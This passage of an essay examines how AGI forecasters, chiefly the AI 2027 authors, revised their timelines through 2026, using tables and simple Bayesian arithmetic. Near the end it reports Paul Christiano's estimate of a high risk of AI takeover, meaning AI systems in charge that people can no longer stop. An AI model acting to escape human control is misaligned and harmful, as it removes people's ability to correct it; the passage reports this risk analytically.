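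This forecaster breaks the trust rule. Suppose he had started by giving equal trust to his own method, which says 90% a year, and to a rival's, which says 10%. His chance for the first year would have been 50%. After one miss, his trust in his own method should have fallen from 50% to 10%, which brings his chance for the second year down to 18%. Davidson builds this kind of doubt into his model by spreading his trust over several versions, including one in which AGI is impossible, and shifting it toward those that gave the highest probability to the failure so far. A forecaster who puts 90% on a year, misses, and then trusts the same method as much as before is doubling down, even if each forecast follows from the last.

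To apply either test, we need to know more about the forecaster's earlier beliefs than the median. The two forecasters both had a median of 2032 at the start of 2027, but after four years without AGI, one should move it to 2036 and the other to 2034. If they had published only "2032", nobody could tell whether a new date of 2034 was the full revision that a forecaster's earlier beliefs required or only half of it.

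## How the authors of AI 2027 changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published enough of its earlier beliefs for outsiders to apply these tests. Its best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Their record covers a year when AI progressed more slowly than in their scenario and another when it may have moved ahead of it on one important measure.

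### Median dates since 2018

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed both men's past median forecasts for AGI, often with links to the original statements. Here are the forecasts side by side, with the reasons they gave at the time or later.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | None recorded |
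| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | None recorded for Kokotajlo |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland forgets exactly, but probably GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early results from the group's model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
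| February 2025 | 2028 | 2032 | An argument about the gap between test scores and real work persuaded Kokotajlo |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The model gave early dates for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2028 | 2033 | Lifland corrected the model and took account of evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo discussed timelines with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
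| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events were slower than the scenario, and a new model gave later dates |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The group had finished the new model |

The oldest dates are partly guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, which the group thinks may imply a median of about 2070. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so part of the jump from 2050 to 2030 may be due to forecasting a different event. OpenAI had also released GPT-3 in the meantime, but the record doesn't include it as a reason.

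Until January 2025, every change to the forecasts moved AGI closer. The reasons were partly test results and partly social. In 2021 Lifland gave less weight to early dates because he thought people who already believed in them were more likely to work on AI safety. By mid-2024 he had moved his own median to 2035, by his own account at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around such people. He may have learned something from them, but sects also spread their beliefs through this kind of contact.

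Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to December 2030, or about three and a half years later. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, it would have moved only one year. He made the change while his original date was still in the future. We can't calculate whether he moved the forecast far enough, because he hadn't said beforehand how likely the disappointing results would be if his view were right and if a rival view were right, as Tetlock's experts had.

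Lifland's median forecast moved from 2031 to 2035 in nine months. He expected AGI later than Kokotajlo throughout, and their medians were about three years apart when they published the scenario together. The group's model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but Lifland gave 2030 to allow for errors in the model that nobody had noticed. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

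### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group started its first draft in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028, and 2027 was only the modal year. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this to the foreword in November 2025. Before that, the foreword described the scenario as the authors' best guess about what the future might look like, and a reader could easily have taken the year in the title for a median.

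In January 2026, newspapers including *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post* reported that the forecasts had moved later. They compared the old mode with new medians, and they attributed to Kokotajlo some dates that came from Lifland's settings, which the group's website displayed by default.

Even after the group's correction, Voss (2026) wrote that October, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034, a delay of seven years. His median had actually moved from 2028, when AI 2027 was published, to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, and by October he had moved it earlier.

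### How the predictions scored

The AI Futures Project also grades the scenario's dated predictions and expresses the result as a pace, where 100% means the world is moving as fast as the scenario. In February 2026 it put the pace at about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but the group thought that was a worse measure and led with the lower figure. In July, with more data, it changed its estimate to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%, depending on what one counts and how one averages it.

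OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Whether progress on coding tasks also kept up depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The forecasters disclosed both numbers. A strict grader would use the graph, since that is what readers saw.

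During 2025, the forecasters decided that they had overestimated from the start how much AI speeds up AI research. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the scenario. This error matters a great deal because the scenario depends on AI helping to build better AI.

The scenario's other clear miss was its prediction that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority. The group concedes that it would probably have heard by now if this had happened.

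*Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post by an outsider, graded the early predictions more generously. It found events only about one month behind the predictions for mid-2025, although its author called these the easiest to verify.

Two details of the August grading deserve some suspicion. First, the AI Futures Project dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The scenario had been too optimistic about one of these, a software test. The group listed this as a minor change of method, but it may explain part of the rise from 65%. Second, the group's biggest error was its prediction about public interest in AI. The survey it had chosen showed no change, but AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, so the group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. The group may be right, but looking for a better measure only after a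 miss is the kind of thing Tetlock's experts did.

The group used the grades to correct its dates. AI 2027 describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it settled on mid-2028 to mid-2030. It was still defending the forecast as wrong only in its timing, but it calculated how far off the timing was.

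### Three milestones in 2026

In 2026 the group published forecasts for several milestones, which news reports often lump together as "AGI" or "superintelligence". The dates below are Kokotajlo's medians, except for the November entries, which cover all the authors.

| Milestone | Definition | January | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
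| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI | – | – | About the end of 2028 | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The group uses "AGI" only for the last of these. An AI could write all of a company's software and still choose poor experiments, and one that was excellent at AI research could still be a mediocre lawyer.

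In April Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, a change about as large as Kokotajlo's. The main reason was that coding agents had improved faster than expected. But the AI Futures Project also reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, from completing tasks that take a skilled person three years to completing tasks that take one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it reaches one year about six months before it reaches three. So the lower requirement, which he based on his impression of one model, could account for more than a third of his year-and-a-half change.

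Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines hadn't changed much, although Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were each about half a year earlier than before. Kokotajlo's median was now November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

They had added a method based on "uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was currently 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that each doubling took five months. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. (The full model, in which the doublings speed up, gives an earlier date.)

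The calculated date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average uplift of 4, which puts the date in September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, based on a study of programmers, puts it in spring 2030.

The forecasters found it encouraging that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and the length of coding tasks all gave similar dates. But they chose the inputs themselves, and they admitted in a footnote that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own figures for it.

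The forecasters also changed what they were forecasting. Some had allowed for the possibility that governments would slow AI down, while others had not. From August, all their dates assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but gives the forecasters an excuse if a date passes. Tetlock's experts also argued that the conditions of their forecasts had never been met. The AI 2027 forecasters did announce their condition beforehand, and a large deliberate slowdown would be hard to miss, though people could disagree about a modest one.

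### METR's report and the November forecast

The biggest change of 2026 came on November 10, five days after METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on Anthropic. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

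METR's main measure was an index that combines many test scores into one number. The index for Anthropic's models had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

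Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Roughly, progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, which gives 1.7 when added to the original rate of 1. In a reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario, the speed-up doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027. If METR is right, the real speed-up, which had been far behind the scenario's in 2025, was now five months ahead of it.

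This surprised the forecasters. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They used several methods to work out what it implied for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Median date or estimate |
|---|---|
| Keep the August model, but only the simulated futures that match METR's figures | February 2027 |
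| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much employees think AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

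The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. A model that gave less than 4% to what happened should lose trust, whether it was too slow or too fast, even though discarding the simulations that don't match is a correct way to update within it. If a rival model had given the same event 20%, and we had trusted both equally, we would now place at most 17% of our trust in the group's model. The forecasters looked for what was wrong with it but reached no firm conclusion. This error was in the opposite direction from the one in 2025, so they haven't always erred toward early dates.

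The size of the surprise also depends on which of METR's figures one uses. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the difference, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR suggests that the lower figure might understate the change, because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. The gap might also mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real.

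Reactions outside the group varied. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 estimate of AGI's chances started from almost no knowledge of AI, found the METR report's implication for timelines fairly clear. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that, if one takes the report at face value, AI is already speeding up research much more than he had expected. His view isn't a fully independent check on the November forecast, since the group used one of his simple models as one of its methods.

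The blogger Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with what people were inferring from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's study of the automation of AI research doesn't show whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon surpass experts in every other field. People who expect AGI late often think this step is the hard one, because AI would need data from those fields that AI research can't supply. If they are right, METR's report could support the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without supporting the 35% to 65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic may have been progressing faster partly because it had more computing power for experiments.

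### The case against the forecasters

Critics object that the group kept the title after its medians had moved past 2027. This has probably misled people, and the delay in adding the note made it worse. But the title also preserves the original claim. If the group had renamed the scenario *AI 2030* in January 2026, critics could fairly have accused it of hiding a failed forecast, and it would have had to change the name back in November. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, mainly describes a slower path that the group would prefer, though it looks like a postponement to anyone who reads only the titles.

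Critics also argue that the group's core belief never changed. In January 2026 the group wrote that it still believed, as it had in April 2025, that AGI and superintelligence will eventually be built, might be built soon, and are worth preparing for now. A missed date can't refute a claim that something will happen "eventually" or "might" happen soon, and it couldn't refute Dorothy Martin's later prophecies either. But the criticism is true only of recent years, because in 2018 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was more than half a century away. It would also have been strange to abandon the core belief over the results of 2025, since progress at 65% of the speed of a very fast scenario is still fast. The group could answer this criticism better by naming results that would make it doubt that AGI is coming in the next few decades.

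The AI 2027 authors graded their own predictions, but they reduced this problem by publishing a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes. A critic who distrusts the 65% figure can use it to calculate another. The spreadsheet can't correct for the authors' choices about which predictions to make in numbers and, later, which ones to drop.

The redactions are more serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A public graph supports the figure of 1.9. There is much less public evidence for the 80%, and therefore for the 1.7, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, points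 out.

It would be unfair to compare this with Hiram Edson's temple in heaven, where the crucial event happened out of sight, because METR had no failed prophecy to rescue. According to Mowshowitz, its staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low. The missing evidence is also obtainable in principle, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena it. Until someone obtains it, readers have to trust METR's judgment for the number that changed the forecast most.

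In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), the software developer Alex Wennerberg reads the November forecast as apocalyptic prophecy and is struck by how calm the forecasters are. He writes that if he thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind, not "making pretty charts about it". He suspects that they secretly enjoy the drama. But the group's 35% to 65% is the chance of a very capable AI, not of extinction, and Kokotajlo wasn't calm. The day after the forecast came out, he wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网. Making charts doesn't show a lack of concern, since oncologists also make charts about deadly disease. Some forecasters may well enjoy the drama, but that has no bearing on whether the date is right.

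### Festinger's five conditions

The group meets Festinger's five conditions for doubling down to very different degrees.

Believers' conviction has to affect how they act, and the *AI 2027* forecasters have acted on theirs. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because by then the chance of AGI would be about 50%. But Camping's followers behaved as though they were at least 99% sure, and none of the forecasters is close to that sure of a date. In August 2026 Lifland still saw a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would come after October 2070.

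Believers must also have done something for the belief that is hard to undo. Kokotajlo no longer works at OpenAI, and he and his co-authors put their names to a scenario with a year in its title. Their reputations are at stake, although the scenario also made them better known. Charles Laughead lost his job over a prophecy and nearly lost his children. The closest match in AI is probably the protest group Stop AI. According to Wennerberg, some of its members lived in homeless shelters for the cause, and some chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

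Whether events can refute the belief depends on how specific the milestone is. Anyone can check a revenue figure. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are harder to check, because both depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between people and AI, a choice it may never face. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would presumably be more obvious, but people could still argue about what counts as "virtually all" tasks.

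Events then have to refute the belief, and the believers have to recognize that. This condition hasn't been met, because 2027 hasn't happened yet. AI fell short of the AI 2027 scenario in 2025, as the group itself announced, but a partial shortfall in the early steps doesn't refute a forecast about how the scenario ends.

The group easily meets the remaining condition, support from other believers. Its members work together, belong to a large online community that takes the danger seriously, and know researchers at AI companies who expect automation even sooner than they do. In April 2026 the group counted those researchers' confidence as weak evidence for an early date. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. This is sensible, but it makes social support a direct input to the forecast,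 though one that critics can see.

None of this group's forecast dates has passed without the predicted event, so Festinger's theory doesn't yet predict anything about the group. The group's behavior, including its revised forecasts, is therefore neither an example of dissonance nor proof that the group is immune to it.

### Revision so far

The changes can still be sorted by the definitions given at the start:

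| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI median from 2070 to 2027 (2018–2022) | Revision, poorly documented | No date had failed, but he left no reason for the largest jump |
| Kokotajlo from 2027 to 2028 (February 2025) | Revision | He named the argument that persuaded him |
| Kokotajlo from 2028 to the end of 2029 (August 2025) | Revision, thinly explained | He mainly referred to another forecaster's reasoning |
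| Kokotajlo to December 2030 (by January 2026) | Revision | Events were slower than the scenario |
| Lifland from 2060 to 2031 (2021–April 2025) | Revision, partly social | He cited test results, but also the company he kept |
| Lifland from 2031 to 2035 (April 2025–January 2026) | Revision | He cited errors in the old model and results from the new one |
| Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier (April 2026) | Revision | AI was completing longer tasks, though Kokotajlo also lowered the bar |
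| Automated Coder about half a year earlier (August 2026) | Revision, on weaker evidence | The new methods agreed, but the forecasters chose their inputs |
| Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (November 2026) | Revision | METR's report was new evidence, though outsiders can check only part of it |

The August update comes closest to doubling down, since the forecasters became somewhat more confident because their own methods agreed, but it followed new analysis rather than a failed forecast. None of the changes is rescheduling. Neal Chase kept his method and his certainty and replaced only the date, whereas these forecasters changed their model repeatedly, moved their dates both earlier and later, and published ranges spanning decades around some of them.

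Revising a forecast in public is easier before its date than after. Until November, a 2027 without AGI would have done little to discredit the group, because its members thought AGI would probably come later. Their forecast is now much riskier. If 2027 ends with no Top-Expert-Dominating AI and no deliberate slowdown, an author who gave such an AI a 65% chance of arriving by then will have to move their median to the date by which they had originally given it an 82.5% chance. For an author who gave 35%, the new median will be the old 67.5% date.

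## Missed and approaching dates among company leaders, researchers and sceptics

*AI 2027* is not typical of AGI predictions because it comes with so much published material about its forecasts. Most forecasters leave only a sentence in a book or an interview. We can check only that sentence, what happened by the predicted date, and any later comments from the forecaster, who often makes none.

### Dates that have passed

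Websites now collect failed predictions about AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to the 1950s, while AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) mostly covers recent ones. Here are six of the best-known misses:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer and economist (1965) | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | No machine came close |
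| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer (1970) | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | No such machine existed |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist (1988) | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Computers got faster as he expected, but weren't humanlike |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher (2016) | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | The number of radiologists in the US grew |
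| Elon Musk (2024) | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | It wasn't |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (March 2025) | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | AI wrote perhaps 40% of new code |

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted, in 1958, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, about four times as long. If Simon's 1965 forecast was too early by the same factor, the machines he predicted would arrive in about 2043, a fairly common forecast today. One chess title is a weak basis for a correction factor, but it does show that a forecaster can be decades wrong about a date and still be right that the event is coming.

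Minsky's prediction appeared in *Life* magazine, and he later said the magazine had misquoted him. This is a weak defense, because he had also written in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation. Moravec changed his date before it passed, and in his 1999 book *Robot* he expected machines to match human reasoning in about 2040.

Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock's list of defenses includes "only the timing was off." Still, Hinton admitted an error, and he has a point about images, since reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, though his original advice covered the whole job.

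Musk and Amodei handled their misses differently. In January 2026, a few weeks after his date had passed, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. This looks like rescheduling, because he named a new date and gave no sign of trusting his method less. Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with, but in March he had talked about code in general. Narrowing a claim after its date has passed is a milder version of Hiram Edson's claim that the 1844 prophecy had been fulfilled in a heavenly temple, although someone could check Amodei's claim by counting Anthropic's code.

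### Anthropic's approaching date

Anthropic has a more important date coming up. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had defined the term in an essay the year before as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In August 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, still thought things were pretty well on track. He expected that somebody could build such a system by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027, but said there were many reasons this might not happen.

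According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. An AI that fully met Amodei's definition would presumably lead most of that work. So powerful AI had not arrived by August, but the figure was rising fast enough that early 2027 is not an absurd date.

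The definition of powerful AI has several parts, so it will be hard to judge whether a system meets it. AI is already extraordinary at mathematics, and an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. But Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, says the same generation of models can't edit his videos. By early 2027 Anthropic could have a system that meets half of the definition, and could be tempted to announce that powerful AI is here.

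The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year, requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). By this standard, two of its ten predictions for the previous year were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. But its new list ends with the prediction "AGI 2027", which it doesn't define, so the rule won't help much in grading it.

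### Reactions to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after much hype, and many users were disappointed. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI policy, said the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

It's hard to see which forecast GPT-5 had disproved. Hardly anyone had predicted that AGI would probably arrive by the summer of 2025, and 2027 was still more than a year away. A disappointing model is evidence against early dates, but only Krishnan's word "imminent" suggests how early, and he gave no number. He was right if he meant that AGI wouldn't arrive within six months, but one model couldn't rule out its arrival within five years. These officials treated weak evidence as proof, which is the opposite of the mistake critics expect from believers, that of ignoring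 evidence against their dates.

The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in Obsolete that the 20 AI safety researchers and advocates he interviewed were still worried, though most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a little extra time didn't change much, since even AGI within 30 years would be a huge deal and would call for many people working on safety.

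This is consistent, since someone who moves a date from eight years away to ten has no reason to stop worrying. But it does mean the date was never very important to their case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said as much when he told Lovely that it "isn't about imminence". Critics who want to change such people's minds would do better to argue about whether AGI would be dangerous than to wait for dates to pass.

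Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave numbers. At three different times he estimated the chance that AI would be capable of fully automating AI research and development by the same date, the end of 2028:

| When he made the estimate | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 25% | About 50% |
| After GPT-5, in 2025 | About 15% | About 45% |
| Early 2026 | Just under 30% | – |

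Greenblatt had thought AI might leap ahead in 2025 and succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Instead, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days, only somewhat faster than in 2024, when it doubled about every 185 days. He lowered his probability of automation by the end of 2028 from 25% to 15%, which cuts the odds roughly in half. This means he treated the year's events as about half as likely if automation was coming by then as if it wasn't.

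He then raised the estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), after several new models in a row had beaten his expectations and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or even years. He had underestimated how much longer a task AI can handle when the program is easy to check, because it can keep testing and fixing its own work. He had expected these tasks to be about four times as long as the ones in METR's tests, but the ratio now looked more like twenty. He also listed evidence on the other side, chiefly that AI's judgment was still poor and was improving more slowly than its other skills.

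He moved his estimate in both directions and gave reasons each time, which makes this a very clear example of revision. The reversals are a slight concern, however. After more than a year of news, his estimate was only a few points from where it began, and one reader had asked whether he was reacting too strongly to a single model. Someone who follows every release closely may revise too much, unlike Tetlock's experts, who revised too little.

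### The rush toward early dates in November 2026

Opinion about timelines often swings like this. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says there was a period in 2025 when people were skeptical of early dates, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting that AI was about to improve itself explosively. In its view, AI had been getting a bit more useful every month throughout, which would mean that opinion changed much more than the evidence did.

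Patel was one of the skeptics. In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his own production work and found it hard to get humanlike labor out of the models. He thought they lacked some basic abilities, especially the ability to keep learning on the job. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that he expected it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

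His main reason is that AI has become very good at problems whose answers it can check. He thinks much of AI research is like this, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better. An AI company mostly wants to know what works, even if it doesn't understand why. He also cites signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. During the summer of 2026, for example, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who relied most on AI went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth.

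Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One of them, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is choosing a measure the AI can't game. Patel replied that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Wu's point seems stronger than he allows, at least for skills like judgment that nobody knows how to score.

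He still holds his old objection that AI doesn't learn on the job as people do, but he no longer thinks this will stop it from automating AI research, after which AI could overcome the problem itself. So he can say exactly which step of his reasoning changed. But he gives no probabilities, so we can't tell how much trust he should lose if 2030 passes without superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave three public lectures in Toronto that same week. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. Field (2026) describes this in *'Sock puppets'* as a three-year alarm bell.

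In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In 2023 he had told Patel that there was about a 15% chance by 2030 of an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors around a star. The milestones differ, but he clearly now expects very advanced AI much sooner.

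The one-year deadline makes this a good forecast to check. Suppose a reader trusts Christiano and a rival equally, and the rival gives superintelligence a 5% chance by November 2027. If it doesn't arrive and nobody has slowed down, the reader's trust in Christiano should fall from 50% to about 41%. That would count against him, but it would hardly be a failed prophecy. Surviving the year would be even weaker evidence against his 10% estimate, since he expects us to survive it.

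Christiano wants the AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. He said "they should stop that right now", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). That makes it seem unlikely that he is promoting OpenAI's product, even though he had just joined the board of the company's foundation.

These changes of mind are not fully independent evidence for an early date. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report about Anthropic, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard Patel's interview with Christiano, which he writes added "further fuel" to the process (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström 2026). He may be right to listen to Christiano,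 but counting Häggström, Christiano and Patel separately would count some of the same evidence three times.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the changes were mostly in the right direction but months late, since the companies had already said how fast they were moving. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, while he puts the chance of even a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%. If he is right, many people revised their forecasts too little for most of the year and then overshot in a week.

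### The skeptics' record

When Gary Marcus announced that *AI 2027* had been "postponed", he predicted that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That forecast is still open. Marcus also cited Kokotajlo's move to a later date as support, writing that Kokotajlo was "now with me" in thinking AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo has since moved his date earlier again, which by the same reasoning should count as evidence against Marcus's view.

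In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus reprints a list of AI models' weaknesses that he wrote in the summer of 2025: they made things up, reasoned badly, broke the rules of chess and couldn't reliably tell the time. He wrote that expecting all of this to be solved within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That window runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so his prediction has not yet failed. It is a very safe prediction, because it holds if even one of the problems remains.

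In the same list, Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists at anything but menial work. That was out of date by the fall of 2026. As Patel points out, AI had settled hundreds of important questions in mathematics, some of which had defeated the best people in the field for decades. Marcus could reply, as the philosopher Toby Ord does, that AI still shows little sign of asking profound new questions. That limit is real, but it is much narrower than the one he described in 2025.

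Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* has also held up poorly. Readers who took the title as a forecast would have expected far less to happen over the next four years. Marcus can correctly say that companies made progress partly by adding new methods, not just by making models bigger. He is also less sceptical than his headlines. In 2025 he thought AGI was about 8 to 15 years away, an earlier date than most experts would have given in 2015.

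Other skeptics have conceded. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a LessWrong post, attacked people who expected AGI before 2030 because of trends in the length of tasks AI could complete. Its author later added "It looks like I was wrong!" at the top.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does, has made forecasts that are easy to check. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself to the point of beating every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, but he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

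Suppose we trust the two men equally and take Kokotajlo's probability of such an AI arriving before 2029 to be exactly 50%. If 2029 begins without one, our trust in Erdil should rise to about 62%. If one arrives by then, it should fall to about 29%. Neither result would settle their disagreement. Patel noticed that they agreed on more than he had expected.

### A forecast that now looks too slow

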